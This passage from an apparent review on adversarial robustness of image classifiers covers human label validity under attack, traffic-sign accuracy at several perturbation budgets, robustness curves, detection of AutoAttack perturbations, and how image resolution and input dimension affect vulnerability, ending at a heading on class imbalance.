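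The most direct evidence on labels comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. Their leading CIFAR-10 model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then tried to label those attacked images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters made the same wrong choice as the network, because the attack had made the image look like another class. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

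The raters were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions, so carelessness and small, blurry pictures don't fully explain their errors. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately estimated, from how scores improve with larger models and more data, that robust accuracy on this benchmark would level off near 90%. When they removed the invalid images, their model's score rose from 73.71% to 79.49%.

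The 90% figure is rough because it comes from only three raters, who were on the research team and so not very independent. The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work finding that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. This makes sense because faint noise has little effect on a robust network, so the attacker has to change what the picture seems to show. Invalid images therefore matter most for the networks at the top of the leaderboard.

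On CIFAR-100 too, a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see in an image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes an image of a house that both the network and most human observers classified as a road after an attack at 8/255. Observers also took an altered image of the sea for a mountain. The note argues for a particular defence, so its writers had a reason to look for such cases, but the cases are still evidence against the assumption that 8/255 never changes the label. The measured accuracy also depended heavily on enforcing the budget. An earlier attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to almost zero, but it had mistakenly used changes well above 8/255. With the limit enforced, preliminary accuracy was over 20%.

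None of these studies measured the limit for traffic signs. If people can still read nearly every attacked sign at 8/255, a perfect classifier could score close to 100% on signs but only about 90% on CIFAR-10. The test itself would then account for some of the gap between the best possible scores. Researchers can check this with a small group of people. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), six people classified photographs from ten ImageNet classes after an attack had covered the images with geometric masks. Their accuracy stayed above 93% at every difficulty level, which confirmed that the masks had not hidden the objects.

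### Traffic signs at several budgets

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) shows how the choice of ε changes the conclusion about robustness on traffic signs. The paper focuses mainly on stickers and similar physical attacks, but it also tests ℓ∞ attacks at several strengths. It uses LISA, a collection of US road signs, and keeps only the 16 classes with the best images to reduce imbalance and blur. This left 3,509 training images and 1,148 test images, all resized to 32×32.

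Their networks had only four layers. For the defence they used curriculum adversarial training, which starts with a small budget, trains until the network copes with it, then doubles the budget and trains again. These are the accuracies under 20-step PGD, with budgets in units of 1/255:

| Network | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 89.5% | 61.6% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
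| Trained up to ε = 4 | 99.1% | 97.0% | 91.9% | 56.5% | 12.0% |
| Trained up to ε = 8 | 98.7% | 96.7% | 93.6% | 76.2% | 28.1% |
| Trained up to ε = 16 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 86.8% | 54.0% |
| Trained up to ε = 32 | 65.6% | 53.8% | 50.8% | 46.1% | 36.5% |

The best network changes twice as the test budget grows. The network trained up to 4/255 is best at 2/255, the one trained up to 8/255 is best at 4/255, and the one trained up to 16/255 is best at larger budgets. The first two leads are tiny, and another sample of test images could easily reverse them, but the differences at larger budgets are substantial. The networks trained up to 4/255 and 16/255 are almost level at 4/255, RobustBench's budget for ImageNet, but 30 points apart at 8/255, its budget for CIFAR-10.

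Even the network with no defence scored 89.5% at 2/255, so someone who tested only at that budget could conclude that traffic-sign recognition is already fairly robust. At 8/255, the same network fails on three signs out of four. Accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. The network trained with perturbations up to 4/255 scored 56.5% at 8/255 against a 20-step attack and 63.9% against a 7-step attack.

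Wu and colleagues ran similar tests on 224×224 photographs of ten people's faces. Whether the undefended sign network or the undefended face network scored higher depended on the norm. At an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, the sign network scored 89.5% and the face network 44.0%. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the sign network scored 61.7% and the face network 93.2%.

The scaling rule accounts for this reversal. Spread evenly, an ℓ2 change of 0.5 moves each value in a sign image by about 2.3/255, but each value in a face image by only 0.33/255. Moving each value in a face image by 2.3/255 would take a budget of about 3.5. At 3.0, the largest ℓ2 budget in the study, the face network's accuracy fell to 3.2%. When the budgets are roughly equal per value, the face network is much easier to fool under both norms. The two networks had different architectures, though, so this doesn't show that faces or large images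 are the cause.

### Robustness curves and minimum-norm attacks

Each row of the traffic-sign table gives five points on a robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against ε. Suppose *r*ᵢ is the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image *i*, with *r*ᵢ = 0 if it is wrong already. The height of the curve is the share of images that need a change larger than ε:

$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{r_i > \varepsilon\}$$

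The curve of accuracy against perturbation budget starts at clean accuracy and cannot rise, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does. If a measured curve rises, the attack has missed adversarial examples at the larger budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* reports a network whose measured robustness was 0 at a budget of 64/255 but 0.453 at 255/255.

PGD and most of AutoAttack are fixed-budget attacks, which look for the most damaging change within a given ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. It solves

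$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq y$$

with *x* + δ a valid image. In an invented example, a minimum-norm attack finds that five images need changes of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 12, in units of 1/255. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 4/255 and 40% at 8/255, and the same run gives the answer for every other budget. The attack may miss a smaller change that would have worked, so the curve is an upper bound, just as a single score is.

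The accuracy curves of two models can cross as the perturbation budget grows. Dong and colleagues compared the Mądry network on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that trades clean accuracy against robustness. TRADES did better at a budget of 0.05, about 13/255, and worse at 0.15, so they advised researchers to report whole curves. They also divided ℓ2 distances on ImageNet by the square root of the input dimension *d*, because the models took inputs of different sizes.

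Scionis and colleagues looked for the same effect in 30 published defences by re-ranking the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. The problem is probably less serious for the standard ℓ∞ leaderboards than these shifts suggest, because the researchers observed only one pair of models whose ℓ∞ curves crossed beyond the standard budget.

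Their alternative is the Defense Optimality Index, which needs no reference ε. For each test image they take the largest change that any model in the pool withstands, and use these values to draw a best-case curve called the defence frontier. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier:

$$\text{DOI}(f) = \frac{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_f(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \rho_{\text{frontier}}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon}$$

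Here ε_max is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The index removes the need to choose ε, but rankings still depend on the norm. The model that ranked first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under the other three norms tested. The index also doesn't make datasets comparable. The best ℓ∞ values were 87.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.9% on ImageNet, but each is relative to a different pool of models. The area can also include budgets so large that people would no longer recognise the images, and a model gets credit for keeping its prediction unchanged there.

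The quality of a curve depends on the attack used to produce it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarises results from AttackBench, a tool that compares attacks by their curves. AttackBench limits every attack to the same number of uses of the network, builds a combined curve from the smallest changes that any attack found, and scores each attack by how close it comes to that curve. A few of the 102 attacks tested were consistently strong across CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. Scores also varied between code libraries, with a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically scoring 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another.

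Scionis and colleagues used this kind of scoring to assemble sets of minimum-norm attacks for several computing budgets. At the standard ℓ∞ perturbation budgets, their largest set matched or beat AutoAttack on 13 of the 30 models, so AutoAttack is still slightly better at the budgets it was designed for. Their sets also contain only gradient-based attacks, so they are unreliable against defences that hide gradients.

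### The dispute over detectable attacks

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue that AutoAttack at 8/255, the standard CIFAR-10 budget, changes images so heavily that a simple program can detect the attack, and that detection gets easier as resolution rises. They say such attacks would rarely succeed in practice, so the benchmark is a poor guide to real applications.

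Their detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into patterns of different fineness and measures the strength of each. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns to tell attacked images from clean ones. One version of the detector uses only the image and another also uses the network's internal features. To measure success, Lorenz and colleagues multiply two rates:

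$$\text{ASRD} = \text{FNR} \times \text{ASR}$$

ASR is the attack success rate, defined here as a share of all test images, not just those the network had classified correctly. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of attacked images that the detector misses. If an attack fools the network on every image and the detector misses 10% of them, the attack success rate under detection (ASRD) is 10%.

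They compared AutoAttack with several other attacks, including DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which both look for small changes. These are the success rates under detection for the image-only detector with a random forest. ImageNet-32 and ImageNet-64 are versions of ImageNet that have been shrunk to 32×32 and 64×64:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-32 | ImageNet-64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0% | 11.0% | 4.3% |
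| DeepFool | 53.3% | 53.0% | 48.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 42.7% | 48.3% | 46.0% |

All three attacks fooled the unprotected networks on every image, so the differences come entirely from the detector. Lorenz and colleagues found that AutoAttack also became easier to detect on face photographs as resolution rose to 128×128. They repeated the experiments with other values of ε and report that the other attacks still did better than AutoAttack at its best setting.

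However, the measure doesn't count false alarms. A useless detector that flags every image would score a perfect 0%, because it never misses an attack. On ImageNet-32, a simpler detector missed only 0.33% of DeepFool's images because it flagged nearly every image.

The F1 scores in the same results combine misses and false alarms, so they can be used to estimate the false alarm rate for AutoAttack. If the tests used equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the random forest wrongly flagged about 8% of clean images on CIFAR-10, 34% on ImageNet-32 and 39% on ImageNet-64. Much of the fall from 11.0% to 4.3% may therefore come from the detector flagging images more readily. Resolution probably does have some effect, because the simpler detector had fewer misses and fewer false alarms at the larger size, and the version with access to internal features was nearly perfect at both sizes. However,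 RobustBench's own ImageNet budget is only 4/255.

A more basic reply is that Lorenz and colleagues attacked networks with no robust training. Very small changes fool such networks, so DeepFool can stop long before it reaches 8/255, while AutoAttack uses the whole budget. Dong and colleagues found that the median ℓ∞ change DeepFool needed on CIFAR-10 was 0.003 (less than 1/255) for an ordinary network, but 0.040 (about 10/255) for the adversarially trained Mądry network. Against the adversarially trained models that RobustBench ranks, attacks designed to find small changes also need large ones, so they would probably lose much of their advantage in avoiding detection.

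An attacker can also adapt to the detector, though the attacks in these experiments took no account of it. Dong and colleagues note that a white-box attacker can design an attack around a specific defence. Here, that would mean searching for a change that fools both the network and the detector. Wu and colleagues cite work from 2017 in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. Wu and colleagues also point out that detection is weaker than robustness, because even a perfect detector doesn't determine what the system should do next. For example, a car that detects an altered sign still needs a rule for whether to stop.

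Robust accuracy at 8/255 is meant to cover every change up to that size, including subtle ones. AutoAttack's examples are easy to detect, but other changes within that limit may not be. The critique's warning against applying CIFAR-10 results to larger images is more convincing, because the same ε allows a different total change there and a detector has many more pixels to examine.

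## Image resolution and the number of input dimensions

At a fixed ℓ∞ budget, a larger image gives the attacker more values to change. Networks are far more robust on MNIST's small digits than on ImageNet's large photographs. For both reasons, many researchers have suspected that high resolution itself makes images harder to defend. The evidence is mixed, partly because "resolution" covers several properties that usually but not necessarily increase together.

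### Four meanings of resolution

Pixel count is height times width. Input dimension, *d*, also counts the colour channels, so for a colour image it is three times the pixel count. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the images of a dataset vary. If every photograph showed the same sign from the same spot and only the brightness of the lighting changed, the intrinsic dimension would be one, however many pixels the camera had. Visible detail is what a person can make out in the picture.

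| Change to a dataset | Pixel count | Input dimension | Intrinsic dimension | Visible detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy each pixel into a 2×2 block | 4 times | 4 times | Same | Same |
| Add a plain grey border | Rises | Rises | Same | Same |
| Shrink large photographs | Falls | Falls | Nearly the same | Falls |
| Retake the photographs with a sharper camera | Rises | Rises | May rise | Rises |

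Researchers have to estimate intrinsic dimension, usually from how close each image is to its nearest neighbours. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, used two such methods and got 13 to 15 for MNIST and 28 to 32 for CIFAR-10. A third method, which fits flat surfaces to small neighbourhoods, gave 38 for MNIST and only 9 for CIFAR-10, so which dataset has the higher intrinsic dimension depends on the method. All the estimates are far below the input dimensions, which are 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

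The three estimates agree better on the effect of resizing. Increasing the resolution of ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches from 64×64 to 320×320 multiplied the input dimension by 25, but one estimate stayed at 12 and the other two rose only from 20.9 to 22.8 and from 28.9 to 31.3.

### The geometric argument

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved that under certain conditions no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. The proof uses a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure: almost all of the space lies close to any region that fills half of it. The argument has four premises:

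1. Each image is a point in a cube with *d* axes, one for each input value, and every axis runs from 0 to 1.
2. The images of class *c* follow a probability density that never exceeds some finite number *U_c*. If the class were spread evenly over the whole cube, the density would be 1 everywhere, which is the smallest maximum possible.
3. The classifier gives every point in the cube a label, and the points it labels *c* fill at most half of the volume. At most one class can break this condition.
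4. Take any region that fills at least half of the cube, and add every point within an ℓ2 distance ε of it. The enlarged region misses at most a fraction e^(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube, whatever the value of *d*.

Now apply the fourth premise to all the points that the classifier does not label *c*. An image of class *c* is safe only if it lies further than ε from that region, and the safe points fill at most the missing fraction. The chance that an image of the class lands among them is at most *U_c* times their volume. With at least the following probability, then, a random image of class *c* is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε:

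$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

The published theorem mistakenly has −2πε² in the exponent. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof to correct it.

If *U_c* is 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3%, so nearly every image is within a distance of 1 of a misclassified image. The formula doesn't include the number of dimensions, but that number determines how much a change of length 1 alters each value. A change of this length spread evenly over a 32×32 colour image moves each value by about 4.6/255, compared with only 0.66/255 for a 224×224 image. If image classes really were spread evenly through the cube, very small changes to each value would therefore be enough to cause errors in any classifier at high resolution.

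The guarantee therefore depends on *U_c*. If a class is spread evenly over a smaller cube with sides half as long, it fills 2^(−*d*) of the whole volume. Its density is then 2^*d*, which has more than 900 digits for a 32×32 colour image. At that density, the formula gives a useful guarantee only when ε reaches about 0.47√*d*. This changes each value by about 120/255 at any resolution, which is enough to wreck the picture. So even this modest crowding removes the penalty for high dimension.

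Real images may be far more crowded than that. If they lie on a thin surface inside the cube, their density is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply directly. Shafahi and colleagues reply that adding a little random noise to every pixel gives the surface some thickness. They also list other ways a classifier might resist attack. It could answer "don't know" for most of the cube, though an attacker could then push images into that region. Adversarial examples might also exist but be too hard to compute.

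For ℓ∞ attacks, which most benchmarks use, the theorem is much weaker. The formula is the same, but an ℓ∞ change cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing when *U_c* is large. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the result is close to the best possible for the cube, and that its weakness is not a flaw in their proof.

### Enlarged digits against small photographs

Shafahi and colleagues argued that dimension does not explain why some datasets are harder than others. They made larger versions of MNIST by replacing each pixel with a *b*×*b* block of identical pixels, and proved that the best achievable robustness stays the same if the ℓ2 budget grows by a factor of *b*.

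The proof converts a classifier for one image size into a classifier for the other. A large-image network can classify a small image after the image is enlarged, which turns a change of length ε into one of length *b*ε. A small-image network can classify a large image after each block is averaged into one pixel, which turns a change of length *b*ε into one of length at most ε. Any robustness available at one size is therefore available at the other.

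In experiments, ordinary training fell short of the theorem's prediction, and networks for the enlarged digits were much easier to fool than networks for the originals. Adversarial training matched the prediction, with a robustness curve twice as wide for 56×56 digits as for 28×28, and twice as wide again for 112×112.

Shafahi and colleagues then compared 56×56 MNIST digits with CIFAR-10. The two datasets have almost the same input dimension (3,136 and 3,072) and ten classes each, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. This is good evidence that input dimension isn't responsible for the gap between digits and photographs. They attribute the gap to the complexity of the images. Neighbouring pixels in MNIST are highly correlated, which packs the digits tightly and makes *U_c* large, while CIFAR-10 images vary more. This explanation is less certain,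 because they did not measure *U_c* for either dataset, and digits also differ from photographs in other ways, such as having nearly black-and-white pixels.

### One neuron with many inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues disagree with this kind of analysis and think that if networks become more vulnerable on larger images, the cause should lie in the networks. They argue that image data don't spread out as pixels are added, because neighbouring pixels become more alike, and that a sharper picture should make recognition easier.

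Their explanation starts with a single neuron that computes a weighted sum of the pixel values, *o* = Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. Before training, the weights are random, with a variance of 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs. This variance keeps the output about the same size as *d* grows. A typical weight therefore has a size of about 1/√*d*.

An ℓ∞ attacker raises every value whose weight is positive and lowers every value whose weight is negative, each by ε. All *d* contributions push the output in the same direction:

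$$\Delta o = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| \approx \varepsilon \cdot d \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

Random noise of the same size would move the output by only about ε, because its contributions mostly cancel. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 multiplies *d* by 49, so the attacker can move the output seven times as far, although the unperturbed output stays the same size. To prevent this growth, the weights would have to shrink like 1/*d*, but standard initial weights shrink more slowly. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier predicted growth in proportion to *d* because they did not account for the weights shrinking.

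The same √*d* growth appears for ℓ2 attacks if the budget increases with image size to keep the change per input value constant. If the ℓ2 budget stays fixed, this growth disappears, because the weight vector has an ℓ2 norm of about 1 at any image size.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the result to deep networks with fully connected or convolutional layers in almost any arrangement. The proof covers only untrained networks and excludes residual networks (ResNets), which many robustness experiments use.

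To test how training affects the link between image size and vulnerability, one study enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. It then trained a separate network for each size, all with the same number of parameters. After ordinary training, vulnerability grew with √*d*, where *d* is the number of input dimensions. Adversarial training with PGD made this growth slower, and training against larger perturbations slowed it further, until vulnerability no longer depended on image size. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. As the training attack got stronger, this accuracy stayed steady at first, then began to fall at about the strength where the dependence on size disappeared.

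At equal clean accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32×32. This agrees with the theorem on enlarged digits. However, the attack budget was only 0.08% of the pixel range (about 0.2/255), roughly a fortieth of the 8/255 usually used on CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show that the same holds at that larger budget.

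Enlarging an image adds no detail, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested real photographs. They merged ImageNet classes into a 12-class set of about 80,000 images at 256×256 and made shrunken copies. Vulnerability again rose with dimension, but adversarially trained networks achieved a much better balance of accuracy and robustness on the full-size images than on the shrunken ones. Adversarial training can apparently use the extra detail while limiting the harm from the extra dimensions.

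### The gap between input and intrinsic dimension

Haldar and colleagues explain how extra input dimensions can help an attacker. If every MNIST digit had the same grey border, any weight the network gave to a border pixel would only add a constant to its output, and nothing in ordinary training would remove that weight. An attacker who changed the border could use all of these weights at once, and a person would still read the same digit.

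They call such changes off-manifold because they leave the thin surface where the real images lie. On-manifold changes stay on that surface and tend to alter what the picture shows. The dimension gap, *g*, is the input dimension minus the intrinsic dimension. For a two-layer network that has finished ordinary training on two well-separated classes, they proved an upper limit on the smallest off-manifold change that fools it. Measured in ℓ∞, this limit shrinks towards zero as *g* grows. If the intrinsic dimension is fixed and the data are scaled as in their simulations, the limit falls roughly as √(log *g* / *g*), close to the 1/√*d* rate derived from the single neuron. Measured in ℓ2, it levels off at a constant.

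In experiments with padded digit images, networks became easier to fool as the border grew wider, and the ℓ2 change needed for an attack fell and then levelled off. ℓ∞ attacks also worked better on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, when the images had wider borders. ResNet-18 networks trained on dog and church photographs at 64×64, 128×128 and 320×320 all reached about 99% clean accuracy, but PGD fooled them more easily as the images got larger.

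One of their simulations seems to conflict with the idea that CIFAR-10 is harder to defend because it is more complex. When they held the input dimension at 2,000 and raised the intrinsic dimension, networks became more robust. Yet CIFAR-10 is much harder to defend than MNIST, even though its intrinsic dimension is higher by two of the three estimates. The simulated networks probably became more robust because the class centres moved further apart as the intrinsic dimension rose, which strengthened the signal. In real datasets, extra variation within a class may not strengthen the signal.

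Haldar and colleagues trained all these networks without adversarial examples. They suggest that adversarial training closes the gap because the attacked images vary in every direction around the originals, so training no longer leaves stray weights in directions the original images don't use. They did not test this, but it would explain why adversarial training removed the effect of image size for enlarged CIFAR-10 images.

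### Resizing five datasets

In *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Pan and Zufelt (2020) trained networks on five image datasets, each resized to give three image sizes. They used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at their original side length, half of it and double it, and ImageNet at 56×56, 112×112 and 224×224. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM (an older iterative version of FGSM), PGD and DeepFool, at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. None of the networks had adversarial training.

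On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks were most robust on the smallest images in all but one case. On CIFAR-100, they were most robust on the original 32×32 images against every attack. Shrinking these images to 16×16 removed detail that the network needed to tell 100 similar classes apart, while enlarging them to 64×64 gave the attacker more values to change without adding any information. The best size therefore depends on how much detail the task requires.

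The other two datasets provide little evidence. Undefended ImageNet networks scored between 0% and 3.1% under attack at every image size, which is too low to compare sizes. On CIFAR-10, Pan and Zufelt couldn't get a network above 65% accuracy on resized images when training from scratch, so they started from the weights of the 32×32 network. They suspect that the resulting networks fitted the new sizes poorly, which would make them easier to attack.

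Adding a compression step often reversed the ranking. The methods tested were JPEG, which discards fine detail, and total variance minimisation (TVM), which smooths away small differences between neighbouring pixels. With compression, larger images were usually more robust at small attack budgets. Compression removes some of the attacker's noise but also some image detail, and losing detail harms large images less. On 14×14 digits, TVM did more damage than the attacks at budgets up to 8/255. On CIFAR-100, 32×32 was still the best size under TVM in nearly every case.

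At large budgets, the ranking often reversed again. With TVM at 16/255, accuracy against the two iterative attacks was much lower on 56×56 digits than on 14×14 ones. On ImageNet with JPEG, accuracy on the 224×224 images was very poor at 8/255 and 16/255, though with TVM it was highest on these images at every budget.

These reversals may be due more to the defence than to image size. Compression restored accuracy against DeepFool to almost the same level whatever the budget, which suggests that the attacks were not designed to withstand compression. DeepFool's changes are small, so a little smoothing can undo them. An attacker who planned for the compression might do much better, and the improvement would perhaps be greater on larger images.

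### 192 networks at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest controlled experiment. They shrank the large images in three datasets to 64×64, 128×128, 256×256 and 400×400 pixels, so every version showed the same scenes. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes. ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated images, and the task is to identify which of ten generators made each one.

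For each dataset and size they trained four kinds of network, each in four ways: with ordinary training, with adversarial training, and with two defences that clean up the input first. That makes 192 networks. They then used PGD to search for the smallest change that fooled each network on each image. They measured the change by its mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes to the individual values. The score for a network is the MSE that is enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. These are the scores of the most robust network at each size, in units of 10⁻⁵:

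| Dataset | 64×64 | 128×128 | 256×256 | 400×400 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 66.7 | 10.0 | 7.36 | 4.32 | 15 times |
| Food-30 | 31.6 | 14.9 | 8.65 | 5.68 | 6 times |
| ResynthDB | 7.11 | 3.75 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 23 times |

On all three datasets, a smaller change per value was enough to fool even the best network as the images grew. For the seeds, the MSE fell from 6.67×10⁻⁴ to 4.32×10⁻⁵, or from about 6.6/255 to 1.7/255 per value. Part of that drop comes from a change of network, because an adversarially trained EfficientNet was best at 64×64 and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was best at the larger sizes. For the ResNet-50 alone, the MSE fell from 2.42×10⁻⁴ to 4.32×10⁻⁵, a factor of less than six instead of 15.

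MSE is an average over all the values in an image, and a 400×400 image has 39 times as many values as a 64×64 one. The total ℓ2 length of the change needed to fool the ResNet-50 rose from about 1.7 at 64×64 to 4.6 at 400×400, so the larger seed images were harder to attack by this measure. If vulnerability grew exactly as it does for the single neuron, the total length would stay constant and the MSE would fall by a factor of 39. The best networks on all three datasets lost robustness more slowly than that.

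Adversarial training reduced the effect of image size only a little in this study. On Food-30, the MSE for ordinary networks fell by a factor of between 6.5 and 28 from the smallest images to the largest. With adversarial training, the fall was smaller for three of the four kinds of network and almost the same for EfficientNet. The reduction may have been small because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues stopped each training attack as soon as it fooled the network, instead of using a fixed budget. Any network that was easy to fool at high resolution would therefore have trained against smaller changes.

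Networks for larger images usually had higher clean accuracy than networks for small images, so they could still classify more images correctly under the weakest attacks. They lost this advantage as attacks grew stronger.

Resolution also affected targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong class. At 64×64, a targeted attack on the best seed networks needed on average 3.8 times the MSE of an untargeted one, compared with 2.25 times at 400×400.

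### Why the geometric theorem doesn't apply to these images

The fall in robustness looks like what the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues predicts for evenly spread data, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that their data break its main assumption. The theorem is useful only if *U_c* stays moderate as *d* grows. They estimated how tightly each class is packed by fitting a box around its images, lined up with the directions in which they vary most, and computing

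$$\lambda_c = -\frac{\ln(\text{volume of the box})}{d}$$

The density inside a box with volume e^(−λ*d*) must reach at least e^(λ*d*), so *U_c* grows exponentially with dimension whenever λ stays above zero. The average λ for the seed classes was 0.80 at 32×32 and 2.91 at 96×96, which means the typical side of the box shrank from 0.45 to about 0.05 of the pixel range. The other two datasets showed the same trend.

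With a density this high, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when the MSE is greater than about λ/π. For the seeds at 64×64, λ is 1.82, so the MSE would have to exceed about 0.58. Turning any image completely grey takes an MSE of at most 0.25. The attacks succeeded at an MSE of less than 0.001, so the theorem can't explain them.

The exact values of λ are doubtful. The method needs more images than input dimensions, so the researchers expanded each class to at least 30,000 images by rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. That is about ten times the number of dimensions at 32×32, but only slightly more than the 27,648 dimensions at 96×96. With so few images, the box can appear narrower than it is in many directions, which may explain some of the rise in λ. The basic conclusion is more reliable, because λ would have to be hundreds of times smaller before the theorem implied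 anything about changes of this size.

Tight packing makes a robust classifier possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the classes must also lie far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues could not measure that separation for real images. They leave open whether the effect of image size comes from the data, the geometry of high-dimensional space or the networks. The results on enlarged images suggest that it comes from the networks, because copying pixels made ordinary networks more vulnerable without changing the robustness achievable in principle.

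### Robust models that do better on larger images

The strongest evidence against a general penalty for resolution comes from ImageNet. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, trained eight networks against ℓ∞ attacks at 224×224, then tested them at sizes from 192×192 to 384×384 without retraining. All eight were most robust at 256×256 or 288×288, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points over the training size. These are the accuracies of their best network, a large convolutional model called ConvNeXt-B with a modified first stage, under AutoAttack:

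| ℓ∞ budget | 192×192 | 224×224 | 256×256 | 288×288 | 320×320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
| 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |

At 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 56.1% to 57.3% when the images were enlarged to 256×256, even though the attacker had 31% more values to change. About 0.7 of those 1.2 points came from higher clean accuracy. The attack success rate changed little and was 26.1% at 224×224, 25.5% at 256×256 and 26.7% at 320×320. At 8/255, the benefit of larger images ended at a lower resolution. Robust accuracy at 320×320 was 2.5 points lower than at the training size, and the attack success rate rose from 60% to 64%.

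Unlike the others, this experiment covers a narrow range of sizes and tests one trained network at several sizes instead of training a new network for each. It therefore can't show how a network trained at 64×64 would compare with one trained at 400×400. It does show that the number of input values can increase without lowering robust accuracy, even at the same ε, if the network was trained to resist attacks and the larger images contain more detail.

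Singh and colleagues also adapted their ConvNeXt-B, already trained to resist changes of 8/255, to other datasets. At that budget, its robust accuracy was 54.8% on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes at 224×224, but only 34.2% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes at 32×32. Each flower image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-100 image, so if input dimension were the dominant effect, robust accuracy would have been lower on the flowers. The network was originally trained on 224×224 photographs, however, which may have helped it with the flowers.

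### Which gaps resolution can explain

Input size probably accounts for some of the difference in robustness between low-resolution and high-resolution datasets for networks given only ordinary training. The effect appeared in images enlarged with copied pixels or grey borders, and in real photographs. It is smaller and less consistent for adversarially trained networks, and the extra detail in larger images can outweigh it.

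The number of input dimensions cannot explain why traffic signs are easier to defend than CIFAR-10, or why CIFAR-10 is easier to defend than CIFAR-100. Networks usually receive all three at 32×32, so the √*d* rule predicts no difference between them.

Datasets with the same input size can still differ in intrinsic dimension and detail because of what their pictures contain. A sign reduced to 32×32 may still show everything needed to recognise it, while a bird at that size may not, and signs of one class may vary less than birds do. If a study uses different input sizes for different datasets, input size also confounds the comparison. With signs at 64×64 and CIFAR-10 at 32×32, the one-neuron calculation predicts that the same ℓ∞ budget would push an ordinary network's output twice as far on the signs, which could hide some of the signs' advantage in robustness.

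## Class imbalance

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, but some classes in the German traffic sign dataset have about ten times as many images as others. This imbalance reduces robustness, mainly on the rare classes, and an overall score can hide this loss. Imbalance alone cannot explain why models score higher on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10.

The imbalance ratio is the number of images in the largest class divided by the number in the smallest. It is 1 for CIFAR-10 and roughly 10 for GTSRB. A dataset is long-tailed if a few classes hold most of the images and many classes have few.

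### Uneven training data and uneven test data

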